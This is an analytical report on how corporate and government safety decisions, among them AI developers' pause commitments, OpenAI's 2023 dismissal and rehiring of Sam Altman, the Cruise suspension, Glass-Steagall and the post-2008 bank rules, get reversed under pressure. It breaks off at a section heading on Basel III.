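# How often safety decisions by companies and governments are reversed under pressure, and what makes them last

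## What counts as a safety decision, and when has it been reversed under pressure?

Companies and governments sometimes restrict an activity because they think it is dangerous. For example, a manufacturer might withdraw a medicine, a ministry might halt a line of research, or a transport department might require airbags in cars. Many of these restrictions do not last. They are dropped because people learn that the danger was smaller than they had feared, because opponents with money, votes or good lawyers want them removed, or often for both reasons.

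The examples in AI are recent. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index, a scorecard of leading developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Companies and governments were reversing safety decisions long before AI, and some of the best-documented cases concern cars and chemical plants, because courts made the agencies explain their decisions.

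Political scientists call the reversal of policy in general "policy dismantling". Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear*, define it as the "cutting, diminution or removal of existing policy". This definition covers pensions as well as reactor rules, and it doesn't include the reason for the cut. To measure how often people abandon precautions under pressure, one needs a narrower definition of which decisions count and a way to classify the reversals.

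### What goes into the count

A safety decision is a dated act by a company or public body that restricts something for the stated purpose of reducing harm. The date makes it possible to measure how long the decision lasted. Creating a safety team doesn't count, though it may do a lot of good, because it imposes no restriction that could later be lifted. A moratorium, which is a temporary halt to an activity with or without a fixed end date, does count. A voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep, also counts.

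The word "stated" is there because people back safety rules for different reasons. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* revisits Yandle's theory of regulation, named after bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the bans brought them business. The economics site Econlib explains that such alliances, often unspoken, lie behind many regulations. A safety rule therefore still counts if a large firm supports it mainly because it will hurt smaller rivals, since excluding every decision with a self-interested backer would leave very few.

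This report counts each safety decision as one entry, with one decider and one start date. White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, the US Supreme Court's opinion on a car-safety rule called Standard 208, described a requirement that officials had "imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed, and now rescinded again" over about 60 rulemaking notices. The requirement was for passive restraints, devices such as airbags and automatic seatbelts that protect people without any action on their part. It would have no sensible lifetime as a single decision, so it counts as two. The Department of Transportation adopted the requirement in 1970, and Secretary William Coleman suspended it in 1976. His successor, Brock Adams, issued a new version in 1977, and the department's road-safety agency, NHTSA, rescinded that version in 1981. One event can also produce two entries if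 a company halts a product and a regulator separately orders the same halt.

Sources will disagree about dates. Conservation researchers face the same problem when they count the national parks and reserves that governments shrink or abolish. In the *PADDDtracker.org Technical Guide*, Mascia, Pailler and Krithivasan (2012) advise coders to rank sources by reliability, take the date from the highest-ranking one, and use the earliest year if equally ranked sources disagree. Researchers have since used the approach in more than 70 countries, according to the *PADDDtracker.org Technical Guide, Version 2*. For a company's promise, the highest-ranking source is usually the company's own dated text.

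### The forms a reversal takes

A reversal is a later act, or failure to act, that removes the restriction or most of its effect. Reversals take seven main forms.

| Form | What happens | Date to record |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal | A public body withdraws a rule or order | The day the withdrawal becomes final |
| Lifting a halt | The decider lets the activity resume | The first day it may resume |
| Reinstating a person | A removed leader gets the post back, or equal power | The day of return |
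| Rewriting a promise | A company publishes a new text with the restriction gone or weaker | The day the new text appears |
| Delaying a start date | The decider postpones the day the restriction takes hold | The day of the postponement |
| Ceasing to enforce | The rule stays on the books, but inspections or penalties stop | The first documented day of the stop |
| Letting a rule lapse | The rule expires and nobody renews it | The expiry date |

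Repeal is easy to spot. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives the example of Executive Order 14179, which revoked federal AI safety requirements from the previous administration in January 2025. Reinstatement is usually just as visible, as when OpenAI took Sam Altman back as chief executive days after its board dismissed him. The other forms of reversal are harder to identify.

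Postponing a safety rule can amount to reversing it, as the D.C. Circuit found in *Air Alliance Houston v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2018). In January 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule to prevent accidents at chemical plants and to prepare local firefighters for them. It then postponed the rule three times, by a week, by 90 days and finally by 20 months. The agency argued that this merely kept things as they were. The judges instead measured the effect of the delay against what the rule required, not against a world in which the rule had never been written. They called the postponement a way to "effectively repeal" a rule without following the procedure for repeal. A year earlier the same court had treated a 90-day stay of another EPA rule similarly, finding that such orders are "tantamount to amending or revoking a rule", as quoted by Notice & Comment,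 a blog on administrative law.

An organization may drop a promise without announcing it. Mascia and colleagues, who study parks, do not infer a loosening from silence. If an old park plan forbids an activity and the new plan omits the ban, they want an explicit statement before they count it. That is sensible for parks, where the law exists apart from the management plan. But a voluntary commitment exists only in its text, so deleting the text counts as a reversal even if no public announcement mentions it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in AI developers' safety policies, describes a company that removed a commitment about deleting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). In its public post, the company said only that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments in general.

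Ceasing to enforce a rule and letting it lapse are reversals by omission. The scholarly collection *Dismantling public policy* similarly distinguishes "active dismantling" from "dismantling by default". Mascia and colleagues leave weak enforcement out of their count because they are tracking changes in law. A count of safety decisions should include it, since a worker beside an uninspected boiler is no safer because the regulation is still on the books. Including it does make reversals harder to date. A lapse counts as a reversal when the rule's makers could have renewed it and the danger was still present, but not when a moratorium ends on the date that was always planned.

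The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research finding that AI companies have kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. A company that never began to keep such a promise has not reversed it, because the promise had no force apart from the company's own conduct, so the case is labeled "never carried out" and not listed as a reversal. Published law is different because it creates obligations whatever companies do.

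### Full, partial and restricted

A partial reversal keeps the restriction in name or in part but narrows it, delays it or adds exceptions. Narrowing can mean permitting more within the same boundary, which Mascia and colleagues call downgrading, or shrinking the boundary, which they call downsizing. A delay with an end date is a partial reversal, such as the 20-month postponement of the chemical rule. Coleman's suspension of the passive-restraint rule counts as a full reversal because it had no end date. Proposals do not count until someone with the authority enacts them.

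Restricted reinstatement means allowing a halted activity again under conditions that did not apply before the halt. It deserves its own label because it is less strict than the halt but stricter than the rules that preceded it. Counting it as a plain reversal would make full reversals seem more common than they are.

Courts have undone some reversals. The D.C. Circuit struck down the chemical-rule delay after fourteen months, and the Supreme Court sent the 1981 rescission of the passive-restraint rule back to NHTSA for reconsideration. We still count these cases as reversals and also record when each was undone.

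### Evidence or pressure

A reversal is based on evidence when the main reason for it is new information that the danger is smaller or that people can manage it. It is made under pressure when the main reason is commercial, political, legal or staff pressure, and what is known about the danger hasn't changed enough to justify the reversal. The size of that change matters because there is nearly always some new fact to point to.

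We can usually tell whether a safety decision was reversed under pressure by asking what new information the decision-maker had about the danger, who demanded the change, what they could threaten, and whether new safeguards came with the change.

By these criteria, the chemical-plant delay was clearly a partial reversal under pressure. There was one new fact, since federal investigators had concluded that arson caused the 2013 explosion at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, one of the disasters behind the rule. But the EPA had cited many other accidents, and the cause of a fire has no bearing on whether firefighters should know what is burning. Twelve of the dead at West were first responders. A coalition of industry groups, joined by a group of states, demanded the delay. Their leverage was political, since a new administration had taken office a week after the rule came out and had ordered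 a freeze on pending regulations the same day. The delay came with no new safeguards. Opponents had said that the rule created security risks, but the EPA conceded that it had not reached that conclusion.

A company can be under pressure to change a safety decision even when nobody in particular has demanded it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that rivals can undercut a company that spends money on safety, which wears down commitments over time. When a company cites its rivals as the reason for loosening a promise, that counts as commercial pressure, and the threat is lost business.

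The 1981 rescission is harder to classify. Secretary Andrew Lewis reopened the passive-restraint rule in February of that year, citing changed economic circumstances, especially the car industry's difficulties. By the time NHTSA rescinded the rule, it had a better argument. It had once expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but manufacturers now planned automatic belts for about 99%, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave detached. The agency therefore no longer trusted its forecast of lives saved and did not think the rule was worth its cost of roughly $1 billion. This was real new information about the remedy, but the danger had not changed. White replied that, even taken at face value, it justified no more than disallowing detachable belts. The agency still held that airbags worked, and it had not considered requiring them. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting in part, thought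 the agency had adequately explained its view of the belts.

A case is "mixed" when the new information supports only part of the change, or when evidence and pressure arrived together and the documents do not show which one led to the decision. Mixed cases are common because the people who lose most from a restriction have the most reason to pay for studies of it, and an official under pressure has every reason to look for a respectable argument. A case is "unknown" when the record gives no usable reason for the change, a category Mascia and colleagues also use. Anyone computing a rate can then do so with and without the mixed cases to see how much the result depends on them.

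### Motives, and whether the reversal was right

All this assumes that we can tell why somebody acted, but stated reasons are unreliable evidence of motive. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about the census rather than safety. The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask people about citizenship and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal papers showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, with no mention of that Act. His policy director set out to "find the best rationale" and tried to get two other offices to request the data before the Secretary approached the Attorney General himself. The Justice Department then made the request but declined to discuss other ways of meeting it. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason seemed "contrived".

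An outsider can look elsewhere for the signs of pretext found in the census case: a decision made before its reason, a search for someone to supply the reason, and no interest in alternatives. But the judges had more than 12,000 pages of internal material, and hardly anyone studying a company will get that kind of access. They also held that unstated political motives alone do not discredit a decision. Even so, Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back* reports that Justice Clarence Thomas worried the ruling had opened a "Pandora's box" of similar challenges.

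The opposite mistake is to assume pressure whenever somebody gained from a decision. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a book on how industries bend regulation to their own ends, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars do this constantly. They note that a son who quarrelled with his father days before the father's murder is a reasonable suspect, but the quarrel doesn't prove his guilt. They want evidence that policy moved away from a defined public interest, that the industry intended the shift, and that it acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They accept that this standard will miss some real cases. This report likewise counts a decision as reversed "under pressure" only if there was a documented demand or threat; a rise in the share price is not enough. AI companies often leave little documentation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety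 Frameworks* (2025) notes that without change logs or published rationales, outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening, and that a change in the public text may not reflect any change in practice, so some of these cases will have to remain classified as "unknown".

A reversal made under pressure can still be lawful and defensible. People often impose halts quickly and on thin information, so some probably don't deserve to last. Pressure can also reveal what burdens a restriction imposes, and on whom. Rehnquist thought the 1981 change probably had to do with the election of a new president from another party, and called that "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reweighing costs and benefits. American courts broadly allow such reversals. As the D.C. Circuit restated the rule, an agency that changes course needs good reasons, but they need not be better than the old ones. It owes a fuller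 explanation when it contradicts its own earlier findings of fact. Conversely, a reversal made without pressure can be wrong, since a decider may lift a halt on honest evidence that later proves mistaken.

### An invented factory

Suppose a company makes solvents on four production lines. On 3 March vapour leaks from line one and puts two workers in hospital. The next morning the company stops all four lines, saying it wants to prevent an explosion. This counts as one safety decision, dated 4 March. If the labour inspectorate issues its own stop order on 6 March, that counts as a second decision, which the company cannot reverse.

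Suppose there is no such order. Engineers find cracked seals on every line, replace them and run two weeks of pressure tests without a leak. The plant restarts on 25 March, which is a full reversal based on evidence. If the company also installs gas detectors and caps output below the old level, the restart is a restricted reinstatement, still based on evidence.

Now suppose no engineers are involved. On 9 March the largest customer writes that it will buy elsewhere unless deliveries resume within the week, and on 12 March all four lines are running, though nobody has opened a valve. This is a full reversal under pressure. It would be partial if the company had restarted two lines and kept two shut.

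Or the engineers find and replace one cracked seal on line one, but the customer's letter arrives before they have inspected the other three lines. The company restarts all four lines. The evidence supports only one of the four restarts, so the case is mixed.

A case's label can change when new documents surface. Suppose that in the careful version, with its new seals and clean tests, a lawsuit turns up an email of 8 March in which the plant manager promises the customer a restart on the 25th whatever the engineers find. The case would then move from "on evidence" to "mixed", because the tests were real and would have justified the restart, but the manager had decided before seeing them.

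Whether a decision counts as reversed under pressure does not depend on what people later learn about the danger. Suppose that, in the version with the threatening letter, an inspection in May finds every seal sound and traces the vapour to a delivery truck. The restart was harmless and the customer was right to be impatient, but it was still a reversal under pressure because nobody at the plant knew that on 12 March.

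## Do removals of leaders over safety or risk last?

A board that distrusts how a dangerous business is run can remove its leader with one vote and no engineering work. The removal is also easy to undo, since the leader is usually still available and often has friends among the staff and investors. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, and on 21 November the company agreed to take him back. In the same month, the head of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, resigned after a serious accident and did not return. Much of the difference between the two outcomes depended on whether the people who objected had something the decision-maker needed.

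### What OpenAI's board controlled

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) explained that the nonprofit's board would control the new company, whose main legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of its mission. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the mission and the investors' interests might conflict. The Fletcher School notes that Microsoft, the largest backer, had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

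This was a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that makes a decision hard or impossible to reverse. It kept shareholders from voting the directors out. But the agreements covered only what people would do with their money, so they were still free to resign or to hire one another.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from his October 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened when several directors left in quick succession. The independent directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his removal "disappear".

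### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had removed Altman. Its stated reason was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, was removed as chairman and quit the company in protest. That left four directors: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University.

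By Saturday the dismissal threatened to cost employees money. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that a planned sale of employees' shares was in doubt. The investment firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the parties had expected to finish as soon as the following month.

Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger that weekend with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, under which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended almost at once after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

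On Sunday Altman came to the office, but the directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

The staff letter circulated on Monday, and by the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed too, after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal. Investors were exploring legal action, rival companies were trying to recruit the researchers, and some customers were looking for a second supplier. The three remaining directors still held out, apparently willing to see how many employees would actually quit.

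OpenAI's directors gave way late on Tuesday, four days after dismissing Altman (newspapers usually say five, counting both ends). Altman and Bret Taylor set out the terms in messages to staff on 29 November. Taylor became chairman of a new board with the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft gained an observer without a vote, and the board would oversee an independent review. Altman got his job back but not his seat on the board. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale was soon back on track, with investors expected to buy $1 billion of stock or perhaps more.

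### Why the directors gave way

The employees' threat to resign was believable because they could have moved to Microsoft and kept their salaries and colleagues, which people who resign in protest normally lose. Microsoft didn't need OpenAI to reinstate Altman either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would back Altman at either company, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* (2023) reported that Microsoft's shares reached a record high that Monday.

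The investors' legal threat was probably weaker, given the agreements they had signed, and nobody specified what form a lawsuit would take. The effect of the share sale is harder to judge. It gave employees a strong financial reason to want Altman back, but many may simply have thought the board was wrecking a company they liked. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about his own shares. In court in 2026, he said he had switched sides to try to save the company from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*).

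The directors had the legal authority to resist this pressure, and they were also willing to lose the company. Sutskever recalled that when executives told them OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would betray its mission, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The staff letter attributed the same view to the board. In principle, this gave the directors a strong bargaining position, because a threat to destroy the company has no force against people who are prepared to lose it. But it also gave the staff another reason to sign, and it lost the directors the support of Sutskever, who thought the answer to whether destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission was, at that point, "definitely 'No'".

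OpenAI's directors made little use of their evidence, and their public statement gave no examples. Even Shear, whom they had just appointed, threatened to resign unless they showed him proof of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. This left others to explain what had happened. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley later testified directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

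It is hard to know whether publishing the memo would have helped. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, who spent her two days as interim chief executive trying to bring Altman back. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people named in them because, he said, "it didn't occur to me". He later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He hadn't expected the employees "to feel strongly either way", which was a serious misjudgment because the company depended so heavily on them.

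### Was the dismissal a safety decision?

The people closest to the case have mostly not described it as a fight over AI safety, though it is famous as one. Shear said on the Monday that the board had not removed Altman over any "specific disagreement on safety". The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired in December 2023, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale also found that the old board's public statement was accurate and that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving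 Altman a chance to respond.

One could object that the review was done for directors who owed their seats to the settlement, and that the company published only a summary. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, though he could not judge the investigation itself.

The former directors' accounts connect Altman's removal to safety through the board's difficulty overseeing the company. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). In the same interview, she said he had repeatedly misinformed the directors about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. At the 2026 trial, she described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance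 to oversight, with "no one single cause". McCauley testified that directors increasingly doubted whether they were really supervising the for-profit company, when the stakes for safety were about to rise.

The most specific allegation concerns an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever's memo had a section on the same subject, in connection with GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. His knowledge was secondhand. Murati's sworn testimony is better evidence than the memo, but she is the source of both accounts.

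Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury found against Musk, Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. But the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the jurors did not have to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

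These accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. The directors had concluded that they could not rely on what their chief executive told them, and a board in that position can't supervise safety or anything else. They had not found a dangerous product, though, and the board's statement mentioned candour and the mission but no danger. The dismissal is therefore a doubtful case, because on a strict reading of the statement it was not a safety decision.

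It is much clearer that the directors reversed the dismissal under pressure. The company agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, the day after Shear promised a report within 30 days. It did not hire the investigators until 8 December, so their findings could not have been the reason. Nothing about Altman's candour had changed between the dismissal and the agreement to rehire him, while the demands and threats are well documented.

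At first, Altman returned to OpenAI without a board seat and with a review pending. The review finished in March 2024, and he rejoined the board that month.

The power to dismiss Altman still exists. After a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the for-profit company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. But Altman sits on the Foundation's board, and nearly all of its directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to control. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another such dismissal and thinks the new directors are pressing the company harder for returns to investors.

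### Cruise, where the regulator held the permit

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it. Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, calling the cars unsafe for the public and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. The department said Cruise had at first not shown it the video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and its chief executive and co-founder, Kyle Vogt, resigned on 19 November.

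Neither the suspension nor Vogt's departure was reversed. The suspension was clearly a safety decision, with a date and a stated danger. Vogt's departure is harder to classify because he resigned, and a resignation doesn't show who, if anyone, forced it.

A mass resignation by Cruise's employees would not have put pressure on the regulator, which did not employ them, did not depend on Cruise for income, and could keep the cars off the road by doing nothing. Customers had little reason to protest, since a competitor, Waymo, was still carrying passengers in the city. General Motors had the most to lose and could have lobbied or gone to court. But Cruise was costing it a lot of money, and a company accused of misleading its regulator needs that regulator's goodwill. The pressure therefore led Cruise to replace its leaders and restart cautiously, with human drivers behind the wheel.

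In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. The suspension was still in force when the business closed, so it is unknown whether the regulator would have kept it in place for years if the company had recovered and lobbied effectively. This makes Cruise weaker evidence of durability than it looks. The accident clearly damaged the service, but the owner closed it for commercial reasons, so the closure doesn't count as a second safety decision.

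### Dismissed after warning of risk

At OpenAI, the removals that lasted were of the people who had tried to remove Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats in November 2023, and none of them is on the present board. Toner's position was already shaky. In October she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled it, praised Anthropic. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported the idea.

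In an older case, Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, where he checked that the bank followed the rules. He warned its directors that it was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. The chief executive, James Crosby, then dismissed him. Moore said he was dismissed because of the warnings. The bank denied this, and an investigation it commissioned from the accounting firm KPMG found no merit in his allegations. Moore brought a claim for unfair dismissal, which the bank settled with a payment and a confidentiality clause.

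HBOS nearly collapsed in 2008, and its rival Lloyds took it over with government backing. Moore first spoke publicly in February 2009, when he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee. That week Crosby, who denied the allegations, resigned as deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, which regulated banks. Moore had won much of the public argument, but he did not get his job back, and by then HBOS was no longer an independent bank.

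The dismissal removed someone whose job was to press for restrictions, but it was not itself a safety decision because it restricted nothing dangerous. Moore could threaten the bank with a tribunal and publicity, but the bank could pay to avoid both. He had no equivalent of Microsoft offering to hire his whole department. A risk manager also spends much of his time telling profitable colleagues to slow down, so he is unlikely to collect 747 signatures in his support.

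British employment tribunals can order an employer to take back a dismissed worker, and American law offers reinstatement to people whose companies punish them for reporting certain kinds of fraud. But British tribunals seldom order it, and many claimants settle for money, as Moore did. By the time a case is decided, the employer has usually filled the post, and neither side much wants to work with the other. Vindication also tends to come too late to help, because often a warning is proved right only when the disaster happens.

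### How often do dismissed leaders return?

Management researchers call a chief executive who returns to the job a "boomerang" CEO. Their studies mostly compare how companies perform under returning and first-time leaders, which does not show how often dismissed leaders get their jobs back. The samples of returners mix leaders whom boards had forced out with founders who had retired happily and came back when asked. They also omit dismissed leaders who never returned, who would have to be counted to calculate that rate.

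To estimate how often these removals are reversed, researchers would need to list leaders whom boards or regulators removed over safety or risk, and follow each one for a fixed period. The length of that period matters. Altman returned within a week, and Vinay Prasad returned to the US drug regulator within weeks of leaving it in 2025, but Steve Jobs took about twelve years to return to Apple. By then Apple had different directors and different problems, so his return is weak evidence of whether the original decision could withstand pressure. Compiling the list would be difficult because companies often describe a dismissal as a resignation and give no reason for it. The cases above cannot replace the list, because people remember Altman's return for being unusual.

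## Do financial safety rules survive once the crisis has passed?

A few of the financial rules made after crashes have lasted, but others have been weakened or repealed. Banking laws should be harder to reverse than a company's decision. OpenAI's directors could restore their chief executive by agreeing to it, whereas undoing a banking law normally takes a vote of the legislature, and legislators seldom think about banks unless banks are failing. But regulators can loosen a law without repealing it, and legislators can repeal one when few people are paying attention. Both have happened to American bank rules since the 1980s.

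### Glass-Steagall, 1933 to 1999

Congress passed the Banking Act in June 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. Its best-known provisions, called Glass-Steagall after their sponsors, separated ordinary banking from the securities business. A bank that took deposits could no longer underwrite most securities (buy new shares or bonds from the issuer to resell to investors). It also could not share an owner with a firm "engaged principally" in such work.

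Congress had not defined "principally". In 1987 the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, decided that an affiliate was not principally engaged in underwriting if underwriting brought in no more than 5% of its revenue. The Fed's chairman, Paul Volcker, voted against the decision. The Fed raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and to 25% in 1996. An affiliate could earn the rest of its revenue by trading government bonds, which had always been legal, so a bank that traded enough of them could build a very large underwriting business.

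The rule also lost some of its defenders because of this reinterpretation. Securities firms had liked the law because it kept banks out of their market. Once the Fed had let banks in, the law gave those firms little protection and mainly stopped them from merging with banks. In April 1998 Citicorp, a bank, and Travelers, an insurer that owned a large securities firm, announced a merger that existing law would eventually have required them to undo in part. They had a grace period of two years, which the Fed could extend to five, and they used it to lobby for repeal. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act ended the ban on common ownership in November 1999, after the Senate approved it by 90 votes to 8. Deposit-taking banks still cannot underwrite most securities themselves, but this restriction matters little because another company with the same owner can.

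The banks lobbied heavily, but some evidence also supported their position. Economic historians had found that banks with securities affiliates failed less often in the early 1930s than banks without them, which undercut one of the original reasons for the separation. Some of this work was published before the Fed's first step, so the case is a mixed example of a safety rule reversed under pressure.

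### The Dodd-Frank rollbacks

Congress responded to the 2008 crash by passing the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. The act's "push-out" rule covered swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate or a borrower's default. Banks with insured deposits had to move their riskier swaps dealing into separate companies with their own capital, so that taxpayers would not have to cover losses from that dealing.

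Regulators gave banks until July 2015 to comply, but in December 2014 Congress repealed most of the rule through a clause in a spending bill that kept the government open. Lobbyists for Citigroup had drafted much of the clause, and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, called members of Congress to ask for their votes. Members who wanted to keep the rule would have had to risk a government shutdown over a clause that few voters had heard of.

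The push-out rule was fully reversed under pressure in 2014. It had respectable critics, including Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Fed, who warned in 2010 that it could weaken financial stability. But the argument against it was much the same in 2014, and the biggest new fact, JPMorgan's loss of about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, gave little reason to let insured banks keep such derivatives.

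Congress had a better argument for the change it made in May 2018. Dodd-Frank had imposed stricter supervision, including stress tests and tougher capital and liquidity requirements, on every bank group with at least $50 billion in assets. The new law raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which requirements to apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. A $50 billion bank is much smaller than JPMorgan, and even Barney Frank, one of the two legislators Dodd-Frank is named after, thought the original threshold was too low. By then he was also a director of Signature Bank, which stood to gain from the change. Regional banks pressed for it hardest. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked the Senate for a higher threshold in 2015. In 2019 the Fed used its discretion to relax the requirements for banks in the middle range, a policy it called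 "tailoring".

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held the cash of technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on sales of securities and a plan to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and the bank's managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

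The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* (2023), the summary of its own review, lists four causes of Silicon Valley Bank's (SVB's) failure, beginning with the bank's directors and managers. Supervisors also failed to see how vulnerable SVB was, and moved too slowly once they did. The fourth cause was the Fed's own loosening after the 2018 law. Tailoring had lowered SVB's capital and liquidity requirements. The Fed had also told supervisors to reduce the burden on banks and required more proof from them, so some became reluctant to escalate problems. When SVB grew into a stricter category in 2021, it had a long transition period to comply. The review found that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

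The Fed blamed the 2018 reform for SVB's failure, but the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* immediately disagreed, blaming inflation and the Fed's own tightening of financial conditions. These explanations are compatible, because rising interest rates caused the losses on SVB's bonds, and the capital and liquidity rules affected how large a loss the bank could absorb.

A more serious challenge came from inside the Fed, when Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, commissioned a new review of the 2023 bank failures from the consulting firm Starling. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* gave as the reason that Fed staff had done the first review quickly and with limited scope. Senators objected in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), pointing out that Bowman had voted for the 2019 changes and that Starling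 appeared to have close ties to her predecessor, Randal Quarles, whom they called the architect of those changes. The investigator, Stephen Scott, promised "facts, not politics", as Campbell reported in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (2026).

Bowman announced the initial findings in September 2026. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports her saying that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, and that a "long-standing culture of risk aversion" had made it personally safer for examiners to do nothing. She said tailoring had not caused the delays, and noted that Quarles had stepped down in October 2021, before the weaknesses became most apparent. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the report "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history". In *The Fed should finally admit that deregulatory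 tailoring failed*, Appel (2026) disagreed with Bowman and held the Fed's board responsible for the conditions that led to the failure.

Bowman's conclusion concerns why supervisors were slow, which has no bearing on whether SVB should have held more capital and cash from 2019 onwards. It would weaken one part of the 2023 account if the culture of caution did predate 2019. But the Fed has not released the full Starling report, and the preliminary version mostly assesses three earlier government reviews, as Campbell explained in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026).

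Michael Barr, who oversaw the 2023 review, also had a stake in its findings, since he wanted tougher rules and proposed them three months later. The review is still the stronger evidence, partly because the Fed published it in full. The Fed's inspector general also faulted the 2019 rule in a separate review, according to the senators' letter to Bowman from the Senate Banking Committee.

### The Basel III endgame and the loosening of 2025

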